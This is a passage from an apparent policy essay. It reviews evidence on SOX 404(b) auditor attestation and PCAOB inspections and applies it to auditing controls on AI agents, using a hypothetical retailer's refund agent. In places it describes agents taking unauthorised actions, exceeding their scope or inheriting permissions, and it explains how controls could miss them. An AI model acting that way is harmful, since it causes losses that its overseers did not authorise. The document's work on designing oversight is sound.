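### Companies just above and below the threshold

The main evidence against the requirement comes from *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019) and an earlier study by the same four researchers. In both studies, they looked for companies that differed little except in whether they needed an attestation.

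The earlier study used the $75 million threshold. A company with a float of $74 million is probably much like one with $76 million, but only the larger one normally needs an attestation. If attestation improves the accounts, their quality should jump at the threshold instead of rising gradually with size. The researchers looked for such jumps among companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Because some companies below the threshold have an attestation and some above it do not, they scaled each jump by how much crossing the threshold changed the likelihood of having one.

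Audit fees were about 50% higher for companies with an attestation, and general running costs were about 25% higher. The study found no matching improvement in the accounts, measured by restatements and by unusual accounting adjustments that can signal manipulated profits.

The study also tested whether control reports were more informative when backed by an auditor, by checking whether a reported weakness predicted a later restatement. It found no evidence that management's reports alone predicted restatements less well. Auditors might get the worst weaknesses fixed, leaving only minor ones to report. That should have made the accounts of companies with auditor-backed reports more reliable, but the study found no evidence of that either.

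Comparing companies just above and just below the public float threshold is much better than comparing all exempt companies with all others, but companies that cross the threshold generally also have to file their annual report 15 days sooner. If the rush leads to mistakes, they could hide a benefit from the attestation. Some companies may also keep their float just below the threshold to avoid the requirement, which would make the two groups less alike.

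A larger worry is that restatements are rare, so a modest benefit is hard to detect. Suppose researchers compared 500 companies that had attestation with 500 that didn't, and attestation cut the share that restated from 8% to 6%. They would expect 40 restatements without attestation and 30 with it, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. They could easily miss a reduction of a quarter, which most investors would probably want to know about.

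### What happened after the 2020 exemption

In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the attestation requirement, including many that had previously been subject to it. This let McCallen and colleagues follow companies that lost the requirement. They first posted their paper in 2019 and had largely reworked it by November 2024.

They compared the change at newly exempt companies with the change over the same years at companies just above the revenue limit. For example, if the share with a material weakness rose from 10% to 12% among the newly exempt companies and from 9% to 11% in the comparison group, both rose by two points, and the exemption would seem to have made no difference. The method removes fixed differences between the groups and the effects of anything that hit both equally hard, as the pandemic may have. It assumes that the two groups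 would have changed by the same amount without the exemption.

The researchers found no evidence that newly exempt companies developed more material weaknesses, misstated their accounts more often or made more unusual accounting adjustments. Few of these companies chose to pay for an attestation, so most seem to have thought it was not worth the money. Their choice is better evidence of the benefit to the company than of the benefit to investors, which managers may not fully take into account.

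The result on material weaknesses is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers can count only the weaknesses that companies report. Suppose that before the exemption, 20 companies in 100 had a material weakness and half of them reported it. After the exemption, with nobody testing, 30 have one and a third of them report it. The count is 10 in both years, even though both the controls and the reporting have got worse.

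Misstatements are a better measure, but they take time to surface, and controls that passed an audit last year will not collapse this year. A few years of data may therefore not show the exemption's full effect. The newly exempt companies also have low revenue by definition, and the SEC notes that companies with little or no revenue have fewer serious restatements.

Like other exempt companies, these still had their accounts audited, and the SEC still required the management assessment. The study therefore measures what happens when companies drop the attestation but keep the other checks. An attestation could add more where there is no other outside check, as may be the case for AI agents.

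### Whether the results carry over to larger companies

Neither study included large companies. The companies around the $75 million threshold had floats of at most $125 million, and the SEC now proposes to exempt companies with floats of up to $2 billion.

The SEC suggests auditors' tests may be less useful at larger companies because larger companies have fewer control weaknesses and because analysts, journalists and big investors watch them more closely. If so, and if attestation made no visible difference at small companies, it should be even less likely to make one at larger companies.

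This is plausible, but it relies partly on how often companies report weaknesses, and Rice and Weber found that larger companies were less likely to report the weaknesses they had. The 5% rate at the largest companies could therefore reflect good controls, underreporting, or both. Auditors may also find more at large companies, because the managers who sign the assessment may not see a weakness in one subsidiary out of forty.

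Donelson and colleagues studied companies closer to those now in question, with a typical market value of a little over $500 million in their matched sample. But they had no comparison group without attestation. Nearly every large company has needed attestation since 2004, so there is almost no record of large companies going without it. The SEC also concedes that much of the research dates from soon after the requirement began, and that auditing standards and technology have changed a lot since. That weakens the older evidence for and against attestation about equally.

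### Where the findings conflict

The main disagreement is about whether attestation improves what exempt and non-exempt companies publish. The SEC's staff concluded in 2011 that it probably does, and Ge and colleagues estimate that it would cut wrong self-assessments by more than a third. McCallen and colleagues found no improvement in the accounts or in the control reports. For small companies, their work deserves more weight than the simple comparisons of restatement rates because they did more to rule out the effect of size. Still, their results are consistent with a modest benefit, perhaps even one as large as Ge and colleagues estimate.

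The other findings are more compatible than they first seem. Auditors can find most of the known deficiencies and still miss most of the weaknesses that end in a restatement. An auditor's adverse opinion can be a warning sign of fraud even if management's admission of a weakness predicts a restatement just as well as the auditor's opinion does.

Auditors find many deficiencies, but finding them does not improve the accounts, perhaps because most are minor. The ordinary audit of the accounts is probably part of the reason too. The auditor checks the figures as well as the controls, and can have an error corrected before the company publishes anything. A weak control can therefore go unnoticed without visibly damaging the accounts.

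An AI agent's actions often have no second check of this kind. If the retailer's refund limit fails, the refunds are paid before anyone reviews the month's figures. So the failure to find better accounts at small companies is a weaker argument against attestation for AI agents than against section 404(b).

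## Why auditors miss weaknesses, and what inspecting auditors changes

An auditor can miss a material weakness by testing the faulty control badly, by finding the fault and rating it too leniently, or by never testing the control. Investors see the same clean opinion in each case, because auditors don't publish a list of the controls they tested. The PCAOB's inspectors can see more because they read the auditor's files.

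Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, analysed the PCAOB's private data on control deficiencies at audited companies and on the faults inspectors found in the audits. They conclude that auditors' failure to detect the relevant controls is a significant and overlooked reason why material weaknesses go unreported.

Auditors can miss a weakness early in an audit, when they decide where a serious error could arise. If they overlook a risk then, nobody tests the controls over it, however careful the rest of the work is.

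The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 Deloitte audits and found serious deficiencies in three. In two of them, Deloitte had not identified and tested any controls over the risks in an important part of the accounts. At one consumer staples company, Deloitte had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business units. If those prices were wrong, the revenue would be wrong even if staff processed every sale correctly.

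Larger samples do not solve this problem. An attester who tests the retailer's website refund limit with 500 requests instead of 50 learns nothing more about refunds by telephone.

Aobdia and colleagues also found signs that auditors' incentives and their lack of expertise in auditing controls contributed, and they recommend using more experienced and better motivated auditors. The point about expertise is easy to believe, because a junior auditor can test a control already on the list but may not understand the business well enough to notice that one is missing.

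### What an auditor stands to lose

The company pays its auditor, can replace it, and may also buy tax advice or other services from it. An auditor that reports a material weakness is therefore giving bad news to its own customer.

Chan, Lee and Seow (2008), in *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, compared 56 companies that had to amend their first control reports to disclose a material weakness with 344 that disclosed one from the start. Late disclosures were more common where non-audit services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees, which fits Rice and Weber's later result. They were less common where the audit committee met more often. But 56 companies is a small sample, and a committee may meet often because it already knows about a problem.

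Auditors also appear to lose business by reporting weaknesses. CPA Practice Advisor's *How the Audit Market Penalizes Auditors for Doing Their Job* (2019) describes a study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of 885 local offices of US audit firms from 2004 to 2016. When an office reported a material weakness at one or more clients, its total fees grew by about 8% less the following year than they otherwise would have. That was in addition to the fees it lost when companies with a reported weakness changed auditors. The effect was larger when the office reported weaknesses at several clients or at a big one, and it lasted about two years.

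Cowle and Rowe also found that companies changing audit offices mostly moved to ones that reported fewer weaknesses. After an office reported a weakness, companies at high risk of misstating their earnings tended to make up a smaller share of its clients. The companies most in need of a strict auditor seem to have been avoiding one. Some of the earlier findings could have other causes, such as a weak local economy that hurts both companies' controls and auditors' fees, but a weak economy does not explain this pattern well.

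An auditor can also lose a client by missing a weakness. In the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover*, 29% of companies with a major restatement changed auditors, compared with an average of 11% for all companies. Suppose the restatement accounts for the whole difference of 18 percentage points, and one in ten unreported weaknesses leads to a major restatement. Not reporting a weakness would then raise the auditor's chance of losing the client by 1.8 percentage points. If an adverse opinion raised that chance by more, an auditor who cared only about keeping the client would not report the weakness.

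Few auditors probably reason this coldly, and the calculation leaves out lawsuits and penalties. The incentive may matter more for how hard they look, because an auditor who doesn't identify a control won't have to tell the client that it failed.

Auditors who do report a weakness may also become more lenient elsewhere. In an experiment in *Unintended consequences of material weakness reporting*, auditors accepted more aggressive accounting from a client after reporting a material weakness than after reporting none. The researchers attribute this to licensing, in which people feel freer to be lenient after being strict. Prompting the auditors to think about audit quality reduced the effect.

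### Whether inspections made auditors stricter

The PCAOB inspects every year the audit firms that have more than 100 public company clients, and smaller firms at least once every three years. DeFond and Lennox (2015) studied what happened when inspectors began examining audits of controls more closely, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*

Adverse opinions had become rare by 2010. The Big Four, the largest audit firms, gave them to 10.0% of companies in 2005 and 1.9% in 2010. Among companies that later had to restate the same year's accounts, the share fell from 19.9% to 3.8%. These last two figures are lower than Rice and Weber's partly because DeFond and Lennox also counted restatements that the company had not blamed on a control weakness. In 2009 an SEC official suggested that auditors might be failing to identify or report weaknesses, and from 2010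 the PCAOB directed its inspectors to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

The share of inspected Big Four audits in which inspectors found deficient work on controls rose from about 4% in 2010 to 33% in 2013. Audit quality is unlikely to have fallen that much in three years, so most of the increase probably came from the inspectors' change of focus.

DeFond and Lennox tested whether the criticism had an effect. They collected 13,933 opinions on controls from 102 audit firms for fiscal years 2010 to 2013. For each inspection of a firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits with deficient work on controls, then looked at the opinions the firm gave between that inspection's report and the next. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

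On average, inspectors found inadequate testing of controls in 17% of inspected audits and inadequate evaluation of a known weakness in only 2%. They criticised how auditors looked for weaknesses far more often than how auditors rated them, which is consistent with Aobdia and colleagues' emphasis on failures to detect weaknesses.

Audit firms that inspectors criticized more for their work on controls later gave more adverse opinions. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm with deficient work on controls in 2.7% of its inspected audits (the 10th percentile), and 5.2% for a firm with deficient work in 38.5% of them (the 90th percentile). Criticism of other parts of the audit had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the firms were reacting to bad publicity in general.

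### Real weaknesses or mere caution

An audit firm could respond to criticism by giving adverse opinions more freely, without finding anything new. DeFond and Lennox looked for signs of this in several ways.

Inspectors faulted auditors for poor testing and poor evaluation, but no inspection report in the sample concluded that an auditor should have given an adverse opinion and had not. So a firm could not satisfy the inspectors just by changing its opinions. Firms that had given more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results from it.

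The more direct test used companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, as later restatements showed. DeFond and Lennox assume that these companies had a material weakness and deserved an adverse opinion. After critical inspections, auditors gave these companies more adverse opinions, and the link between a misstatement and an adverse opinion did not weaken. If auditors had only become more cautious, the extra adverse opinions should have gone disproportionately to companies with no known error.

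This is good evidence against indiscriminate caution, but it does not show that every additional adverse opinion was deserved. Suppose 100 companies in 1,000 have misstated accounts. Adverse opinions might rise from 5 to 12 in that group and from 18 to 45 among the other 900. The link between adverse opinions and misstatements would be about as strong as before, yet 27 of the 34 additional opinions would go to companies with no known misstatement. Some of those companies would have real weaknesses that had not yet caused a misstatement, but the study cannot show how many.

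Audit fees also rose after critical inspections, as we would expect if auditors were doing more work. The increase was statistically significant only for the firms inspected every year. DeFond and Lennox cannot say whether the benefits were worth the extra fees and the cost of the inspections. They also had no uninspected US firms for comparison, because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits US public companies.

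The study found that adverse opinions rose after inspectors criticised the testing of controls over particular accounts, but it found no clear effect when they criticised the testing of information technology controls. This is discouraging for AI agents, because most controls on them are likely to be information technology controls. However, inspectors reported that problem in only about 3% of audits, so the study may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

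### What a deficient audit implies about the company

An audit deficiency is a fault in the auditor's work, whereas a control deficiency is a fault in the company's controls. The PCAOB puts the most serious audit deficiencies in Part I.A of its inspection reports, which covers audits where the inspectors believe the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

An auditor's opinion may be correct even if the audit was deficient. If a supervisor approves 50 refunds without reading the requests, all 50 customers may still have been entitled to their money. The PCAOB warns that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially wrong or that the company has an undisclosed material weakness.

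Inspectors often cannot tell whether the opinion from a deficient audit was incorrect. They have the information the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to the company's managers or books. The PCAOB classifies an opinion as incorrect only when its inspection leads to a correction, for instance when the company restates its accounts or the auditor withdraws its opinion on the controls. None of Deloitte's three deficient audits in 2025 was in this category.

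Auditors sometimes dispute the deficiencies that inspectors report. In interviews cited by DeFond and Lennox, they described the findings as differences of professional judgment, and some say they did the work but failed to document it. The PCAOB says it considers such arguments before publishing a finding and also looks for other convincing evidence that the auditor did the work.

Inspectors review only parts of each audit, so a clean inspection doesn't prove that the audit was good. Readers also can't apply a firm's deficiency rate to all of its audits. The PCAOB chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected because of their risk and 12 at random, and all three deficient audits came from the risk-based group.

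### The latest inspection results

The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
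| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates include deficient work on the accounts as well as on the controls, so they are not directly comparable with those in DeFond and Lennox's study. Smaller firms have tended to do worse than the Big Four. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

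Ernst & Young attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Earlier trends pointed to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, about double the actual figure. The PCAOB also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas the year before it had dated all four on the same day. The gap could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings. The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

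The post puts the odds that the Big Four's improvement was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, but that calculation doesn't account for changes in which audits were inspected. Inspectors do not draw a random sample, and the PCAOB cautions that the mix may differ from year to year. An easier mix could lower the rate without better audits or more lenient inspectors.

The published rate of deficient work on controls rose between 2010 and 2013 when inspectors looked harder, so a fall in the rate can't show whether audits improved or inspectors looked less hard. Restatements over the next few years should be more informative.

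### Weaker rules for audit firms' own checks

Inspectors see only a fraction of a firm's audits, so much of audit quality depends on how the firm checks its own work. Aobdia's *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* found that among the largest firms, those with more firm-wide quality control deficiencies did worse audits, even though their staff spent more hours on them.

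Internal checks can also be easy to prepare for. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that the partners in charge of audits could predict when their firm would inspect them and which audit it would choose. Their teams then concentrated their effort on that audit.

The PCAOB adopted a stricter quality control standard, QC 1000, in 2024, but in June 2026, before the standard took effect, it proposed to withdraw parts of it. It adopted the changes in September (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved them on 2 November, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). The amended standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

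The most relevant change removes a rule that would have required each firm auditing more than 100 public companies to have at least one independent person evaluate the main judgments behind the firm's verdict on its own quality control. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that some firms had struggled to find qualified people. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also argued that the reviewer would not be a reliable safeguard, because the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them.

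In a July letter, before the vote, members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group said some form of independent challenge was critical and argued that the board had overestimated the cost. George Botic, a board member, voted for the amendments but was disappointed that the board had not kept the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 companies. He doubted the cost would be significant for them.

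Logothetis's objection is a good one, but it applies almost as well to audits, since a company also chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it. The objection seems a better argument for making the reviewer more independent than for having no reviewer. He acknowledged that a true safeguard would need independent control over the reviewer's appointment, pay and removal, but said this would be difficult to arrange at private firms.

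The amendments also narrow a firm's duty to look for similar problems after it finds a deficient audit. The firm must now look only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion. A failure to test any control over an important risk should usually still trigger that duty.

### Inspecting those who attest to AI agents

Attesters for AI agents would face similar pressures if the company chose and paid them, and the market may not correct this. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research that US audit firms did not lose significant market share after unfavourable inspection reports, while Cowle and Rowe found that firms did lose business after reporting clients' weaknesses. Inspection can counter these pressures because, as DeFond and Lennox note, poor results harm individual auditors' pay and chances of promotion. Someone independent of both the company and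 the attester would therefore need to inspect the attester's work, and should select attestations for inspection unpredictably.

The inspector should also look for controls that the attester left out, which is hard to do from the attester's files alone. The files can show whether the attester did each test properly, but not whether the list of tests is complete. To check that, the inspector needs a separate list, based on what the agent can do.

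For the retailer's refund agent, the inspector could ask the company for a list of every system the agent can use and every way it can send money or credit to a customer. The list might include website refunds, telephone refunds, gift cards and changes to a customer's bank details. The inspector would then check the attester's file for a tested control over each item, and ask for an explanation if a tested control was missing.

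This requires access to the company's systems, which PCAOB inspectors do not have when they review an audit. With that access, the inspector could also check whether a missing test would have revealed a real weakness, for example by requesting a refund above the limit by telephone.

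## Defining the claim, the criteria and the scope for AI agents

Before anyone can judge whether an attester tested the right controls, the company has to state what those controls should prevent. "Our agents are safe" doesn't do this, because the attester would still have to decide which agents it covers, what they must not do and how much failure is tolerable. Another attester could reasonably decide all three differently and reach the opposite opinion from the same evidence.

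The accounting firm Linford & Co describes every audit as an evaluation of subject matter against criteria, the benchmarks the auditor measures it by. Under the standards of the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, someone other than the accountant is responsible for the subject matter. So the company has to make the claim that the attester tests.

A testable claim specifies the agents, the harm, a threshold for unacceptable harm, the criteria for judging the controls, and the date or period it covers. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which adapts the framework most US companies use for section 404, covers much of this. COSO wants every use of generative AI to have defined objectives, boundaries and success criteria, and wants companies to make trust a measurable goal.

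### A claim about the refund agent

Suppose the retailer expands its refund agent, which now handles 40,000 refunds a month averaging $150. The retailer raises the approval limit to $500, and an employee must approve the 2,000 refunds a month above it. A separate software monitor flags suspicious refunds, and a manager must approve any change to the agent's model. The retailer claims that these controls keep wrongful refunds below $1 million a year.

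The agent handles $72 million of refunds a year, so the threshold is about 1.4% of that total, or roughly 6,700 average-sized refunds.

This claim is much better than "our agents are safe", but an attester would still send it back. "Wrongful" could mean a refund that breaks the retailer's written policy, or any refund that a sensible manager would have refused. The written policy is the better criterion because two testers with the same records would usually agree. The retailer also has to say whether it deducts money it later recovers, and whether it counts wrongful refunds that staff approved. It should count them, because staff approval is one of the controls.

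The claim also ignores customers whom the agent wrongly turns away. An agent that refused everybody would meet it perfectly.

Low losses would not prove the claim either because, as with a material weakness, the question is what the controls could have let through.

An attester could test a claim such as "From 1 January to 31 December 2027, the retailer's controls gave reasonable assurance that its refund agent would pay out less than $1 million in refunds that the written policy did not allow." The retailer would attach the policy, a description of the agent, and a list of the controls with the purpose of each. The claim covers the whole year, unlike an opinion under section 404.

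The description of the agent matters because the agent may change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop holding, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper is about developers of the most advanced models, but a retailer that replaces its agent's model has the same problem.

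But they would probably find the retailer's claim too narrow, because they want audits to cover whole organisations and warn against judging the overall risk from one part. The retailer could have excellent controls on refunds and an unsupervised agent in its warehouse. This is a drawback of precise claims. The retailer could reduce it by adding a claim that an attester can test separately, for example that no other agent can send money to customers.

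### How much harm is too much

Section 404 ties its threshold to what matters to people who rely on the accounts, so a company can't choose whatever threshold suits it. There is no equivalent rule for AI agents, and the harms they can cause have no common unit of measurement.

| Harm | What to count | A possible threshold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | Dollars over a period | Less than $1 million a year in wrongful refunds | A modest total can include a ruinous loss for one person |
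| Irreversible actions | Actions that staff cannot undo within a set time | No deleted customer file that staff cannot restore within a day | Whether staff can undo an action depends on other controls, such as backups |
| Data exposed | People affected, grouped by how sensitive the data is | No patient record sent outside the clinic without permission | The company may never learn of an exposure |
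| Physical harm | Injuries and near misses | Machinery stops whenever a person enters its area | Serious injuries should be too rare to measure in a year |

Thresholds are easiest to set for money because losses add up. A company would need a separate threshold for each kind of data, since leaking 10,000 email addresses may do less harm than leaking one person's psychiatric notes.

A yearly total makes even less sense for physical harm. A claim that an agent directing warehouse machinery injures fewer than five people a year would reassure nobody. A year without injuries is weak evidence of safety, because even an unsafe warehouse can easily go a year without an injury. The claim should therefore be that the machinery stops when it should.

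COSO suggests that companies will increasingly judge AI systems against a set of tolerances, such as those for accuracy, data leakage and bias, instead of a single pass or fail. That is sensible as long as companies apply each tolerance separately, so that an agent's accuracy in handling refunds does not offset a leak of customers' addresses.

In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on what makes a use of AI material. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists factors such as the agent's authority over transactions, its access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible, but recommends against universal numerical thresholds. A single number would not suit every bank, but someone still has to choose a number or other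 clear cutoff for each individual claim.

The retailer can reasonably choose its own threshold for refunds, because the money lost is mostly its own. A hospital should not decide alone how many patients' records its agent may leak, because the patients bear the harm. It would be better for a regulator to set that limit, or for customers to do so if they have enough bargaining power to write it into the contract.

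### From a list of agents to a list of controls

Financial auditors choose what to test by working down from the financial statements, as the PCAOB's *AS 2110* describes, so they start with a ready-made list of accounts. No comparable list exists for agents, so the company has to compile one and the attester has to check that it is complete.

COSO recommends an inventory that gives each use of generative AI an owner and records its purpose, data sources, model and importance. It also recommends regular scans or surveys to find "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff adopted without approval. Surveys alone seem unreliable, since employees who broke the rules may not admit it. The attester could compare the inventory with the company's payments to AI vendors and with the accounts and access keys it has issued to software.

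The company and the attester also need to agree on what an agent is. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. Under a loose definition, the retailer could call its refund software an "assistant" and leave it off the list.

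The next step is to list what each agent can do and which systems it can reach. An attester should base this list on the permissions that the company's systems actually grant rather than on the agent's job description. Suppose the retailer runs the refund agent under an account it created for customer service managers. The agent's instructions mention only refunds, but the account also lets it issue gift cards and change customers' bank details. A list based on the agent's purpose would miss both of these permissions.

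Agents can also inherit permissions from other agents that give them tasks. AIUC-1 includes a control against this, but only as an optional one.

Connected tools are also easy to overlook. An agent that can only read orders and send messages could still cause a refund by messaging a second agent that can pay refunds. A vendor may also add a function to a tool after the retailer has approved it. AIUC would therefore assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory, credentials and any other agents it uses. It argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a company has a particular deployment under control.

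With both lists in hand, the attester can work back from the harm to the points where it could arise, and then look for a control at each:

| How a wrongful refund could arise | Existing control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes a false claim | Staff approval above $500, and the monitor | Smaller refunds that do not look suspicious |
| The agent pays too much, or pays twice | Staff approval above $500, and the monitor | Small overpayments and repeats that look normal |
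| The agent sends the money to the wrong account | The monitor, and staff approval if staff can see the account details | Small refunds after a recent change of bank details |
| The agent becomes more lenient after a change | Sign-off for changes to the model | Changes to the agent's instructions |
| The agent issues a gift card instead of a refund | None | Everything, if the policy treats gift cards as refunds |

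The retailer has found several possible design deficiencies without running a test. Some would be easy to fix. For example, the payment system could compare each refund with the original order and reject any that exceeded the price or duplicated an earlier refund.

The attester then decides which controls to examine most closely. The PCAOB tells auditors to give more attention to areas where a material weakness is more likely. Staff approve only 5% of refunds. If those average $800, they account for $1.6 million of the $6 million that the agent handles each month. The retailer pays the other $4.4 million a month, or nearly $53 million a year, without a person's approval. If 1.9% of that went on wrongful refunds, the retailer would exceed its $1 million threshold even if staff judged every large refund perfectly.

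The claim therefore depends mainly on the monitor, although the approval step is easier to demonstrate. Suppose that without a monitor, 4% of the money refunded without approval, about $2.1 million a year, would go to wrongful refunds. For the claim to hold, the monitor would have to prevent a little over half of that loss. It can do so only if the retailer holds flagged refunds until someone has checked them. If staff check them after payment, the monitor reduces losses only by the amount they recover.

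An attester who starts from a standard list of controls could miss errors that an agent makes within its authority. AIUC's submission includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The suggested controls restrict the agent to approved tools, limit its transactions and record what it does, with optional human approval. They suit an agent that exceeds its authority, but none of those limits would stop a $150 refund to a customer who never returned the goods, because that refund is within the agent's authority. Aobdia and colleagues found that starting from a standard list of controls also helps explain why financial auditors miss weaknesses.

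### Who is responsible for which control

The retailer probably did not build its agent alone. One company may have developed the model, and another may have sold the software that connects it to the payment system. A sensible rule makes each company responsible for the controls that only it can change. The model developer controls the model's training and the timing of updates. The software vendor controls how the agent calls its tools and what it records. The retailer controls the refund policy, the agent's permissions, the $500 limit and the staff who approve refunds.

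The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, already separates some of these roles. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* covers matters such as training data and model development. Under its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors check, among other things, whether a provider has audit policies for each cloud environment it uses and has adapted them to the AI it deploys there.

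Only the retailer can make the $1 million claim, because neither supplier decides which refunds the retailer's policy allows. AIUC takes the same view of financial firms, saying that a provider's certificates and model documentation can inform a customer's checks but don't show that the customer has configured and controlled its own system properly. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but the argument holds regardless of that interest.

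Some of the retailer's controls depend on its suppliers. A manager can approve a model change only if someone reports it. If the developer updates a hosted model without notice, the control fails even though everyone at the retailer did their job. COSO suggests requiring vendors to give notice of changes, or verifying the changes independently. The retailer could also pay for a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one.

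### How SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports divide the work

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because companies outsource payroll, data storage and other work to vendors. The vendor hires one auditor and shares the report with its customers, which avoids the waste of having every customer's auditor inspect the same vendor.

A SOC 1 report covers the vendor's controls that are relevant to its customers' financial reporting. The Journal of Accountancy lists these controls among the subjects that have their own attestation rules. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the vendor chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Either report can be Type 1, which assesses the design of the controls on one date, or Type 2, which also assesses whether the controls worked over a period.

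The report also lists the controls that the vendor expects its customers to run, known as complementary user entity controls. For example, a payroll vendor may be able to prevent unauthorized salary changes only if customers tell it when an employee with access leaves. If the vendor relies on a supplier, the report can cover the supplier's controls too (the inclusive method) or exclude them and state what the vendor assumes the supplier does (the carve-out method).

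The vendor's auditor might confirm that the refund agent's software enforces whatever limit a client enters. The retailer would still have to set the limit to $500 and restrict who can change it. If the retailer assumed that the vendor had set the limit, the vendor could have a clean report while the retailer's agent ran with no limit. Anthropic and its outside partner made this kind of mistake when both believed that a test environment had no internet access.

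The attester should therefore identify who at the retailer performs each control that the vendor assigns to its customers. It should also check whether the report excludes the model developer. If it does, the report provides no evidence about the developer's controls over model updates, and the retailer needs to get that evidence elsewhere.

An ordinary SOC 2 report would not be enough because, as Zeltser notes, its scope excludes the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 covers. AIUC-1 has an optional control for documenting how the platform and the deploying company share security responsibilities. Making it optional seems a mistake for any agent whose vendor and user are different companies.

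### The criteria now available

The retailer can base some of its criteria on existing work. Besides COSO's guidance and AIUC-1, it could look at the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and at ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

| Criteria | What they cover | Outcomes or process |
|---|---|---|
| COSO's 2026 guidance | Internal controls over generative AI, including agents | Mostly process, with suggested measures of outcomes |
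| NIST's control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | A set of controls, with the agent versions still to come |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The way an organisation manages its AI | Process |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards and tests for a particular agent | Both |

None of them sets a maximum amount of harm.

COSO comes closest to the language of section 404. For automated transactions, it suggests measuring the share that fall within tolerance and how often staff reverse or override them, but it lets the company set the tolerance. The measures also need careful interpretation, because a low override rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that staff approve everything without reading it.

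NIST is writing control overlays for AI systems and plans one for single agents and another for groups of agents. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes the overlays as fully specified sets of cybersecurity controls, adapted from NIST's general catalogue. The project's page has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It still offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, so an attester cannot yet use the agent overlays. They may also fit the refund claim poorly, because NIST is concerned with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a dishonest customer can deceive an agent without any breach of security.

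ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run a management system for assessing AI risks, monitoring performance and correcting problems. The organisation decides what to monitor. Zeltser says the standard addresses this system, not how an agent behaves. A retailer could in principle lose $5 million to wrongful refunds and still hold a certificate, provided it managed the losses as its system required.

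AIUC-1 comes closest to testing outcomes. Its July 2026 version requires outside experts to test an agent's use of tools at least every three months, including whether the agent takes unauthorised actions or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, a blog post from a voice AI company, describes thousands of simulated attacks and pass and fail rates for each risk category.

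But the requirements don't include a maximum failure rate for an agent. For tool use, they call for qualified testers, regular tests, and records of the results and repairs. Zeltser adds that documentation alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and on harm to society. AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows that a system conforms to specified criteria, from assurance that the controls on a particular deployment work. By that distinction, an AIUC-1 certificate would not establish the retailer's claim.

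The retailer should probably write its own objective and threshold, then borrow controls from COSO and AIUC-1 that address the points where a wrongful refund could occur. Attestation allows a company to write its own criteria if they are objective, reasonably complete and available to the people who read the opinion. An attester should refuse criteria that make the claim too easy to meet. For example, if the retailer defined a refund as a payment to a bank card, its agent could give away $3 million in gift cards and the claim would still be true.

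## Testing whether controls on an agent work

Once the retailer has written down what its controls should prevent, an attester has to find out whether they do. The quickest methods are also the least reliable.

### Asking, watching, reading and redoing

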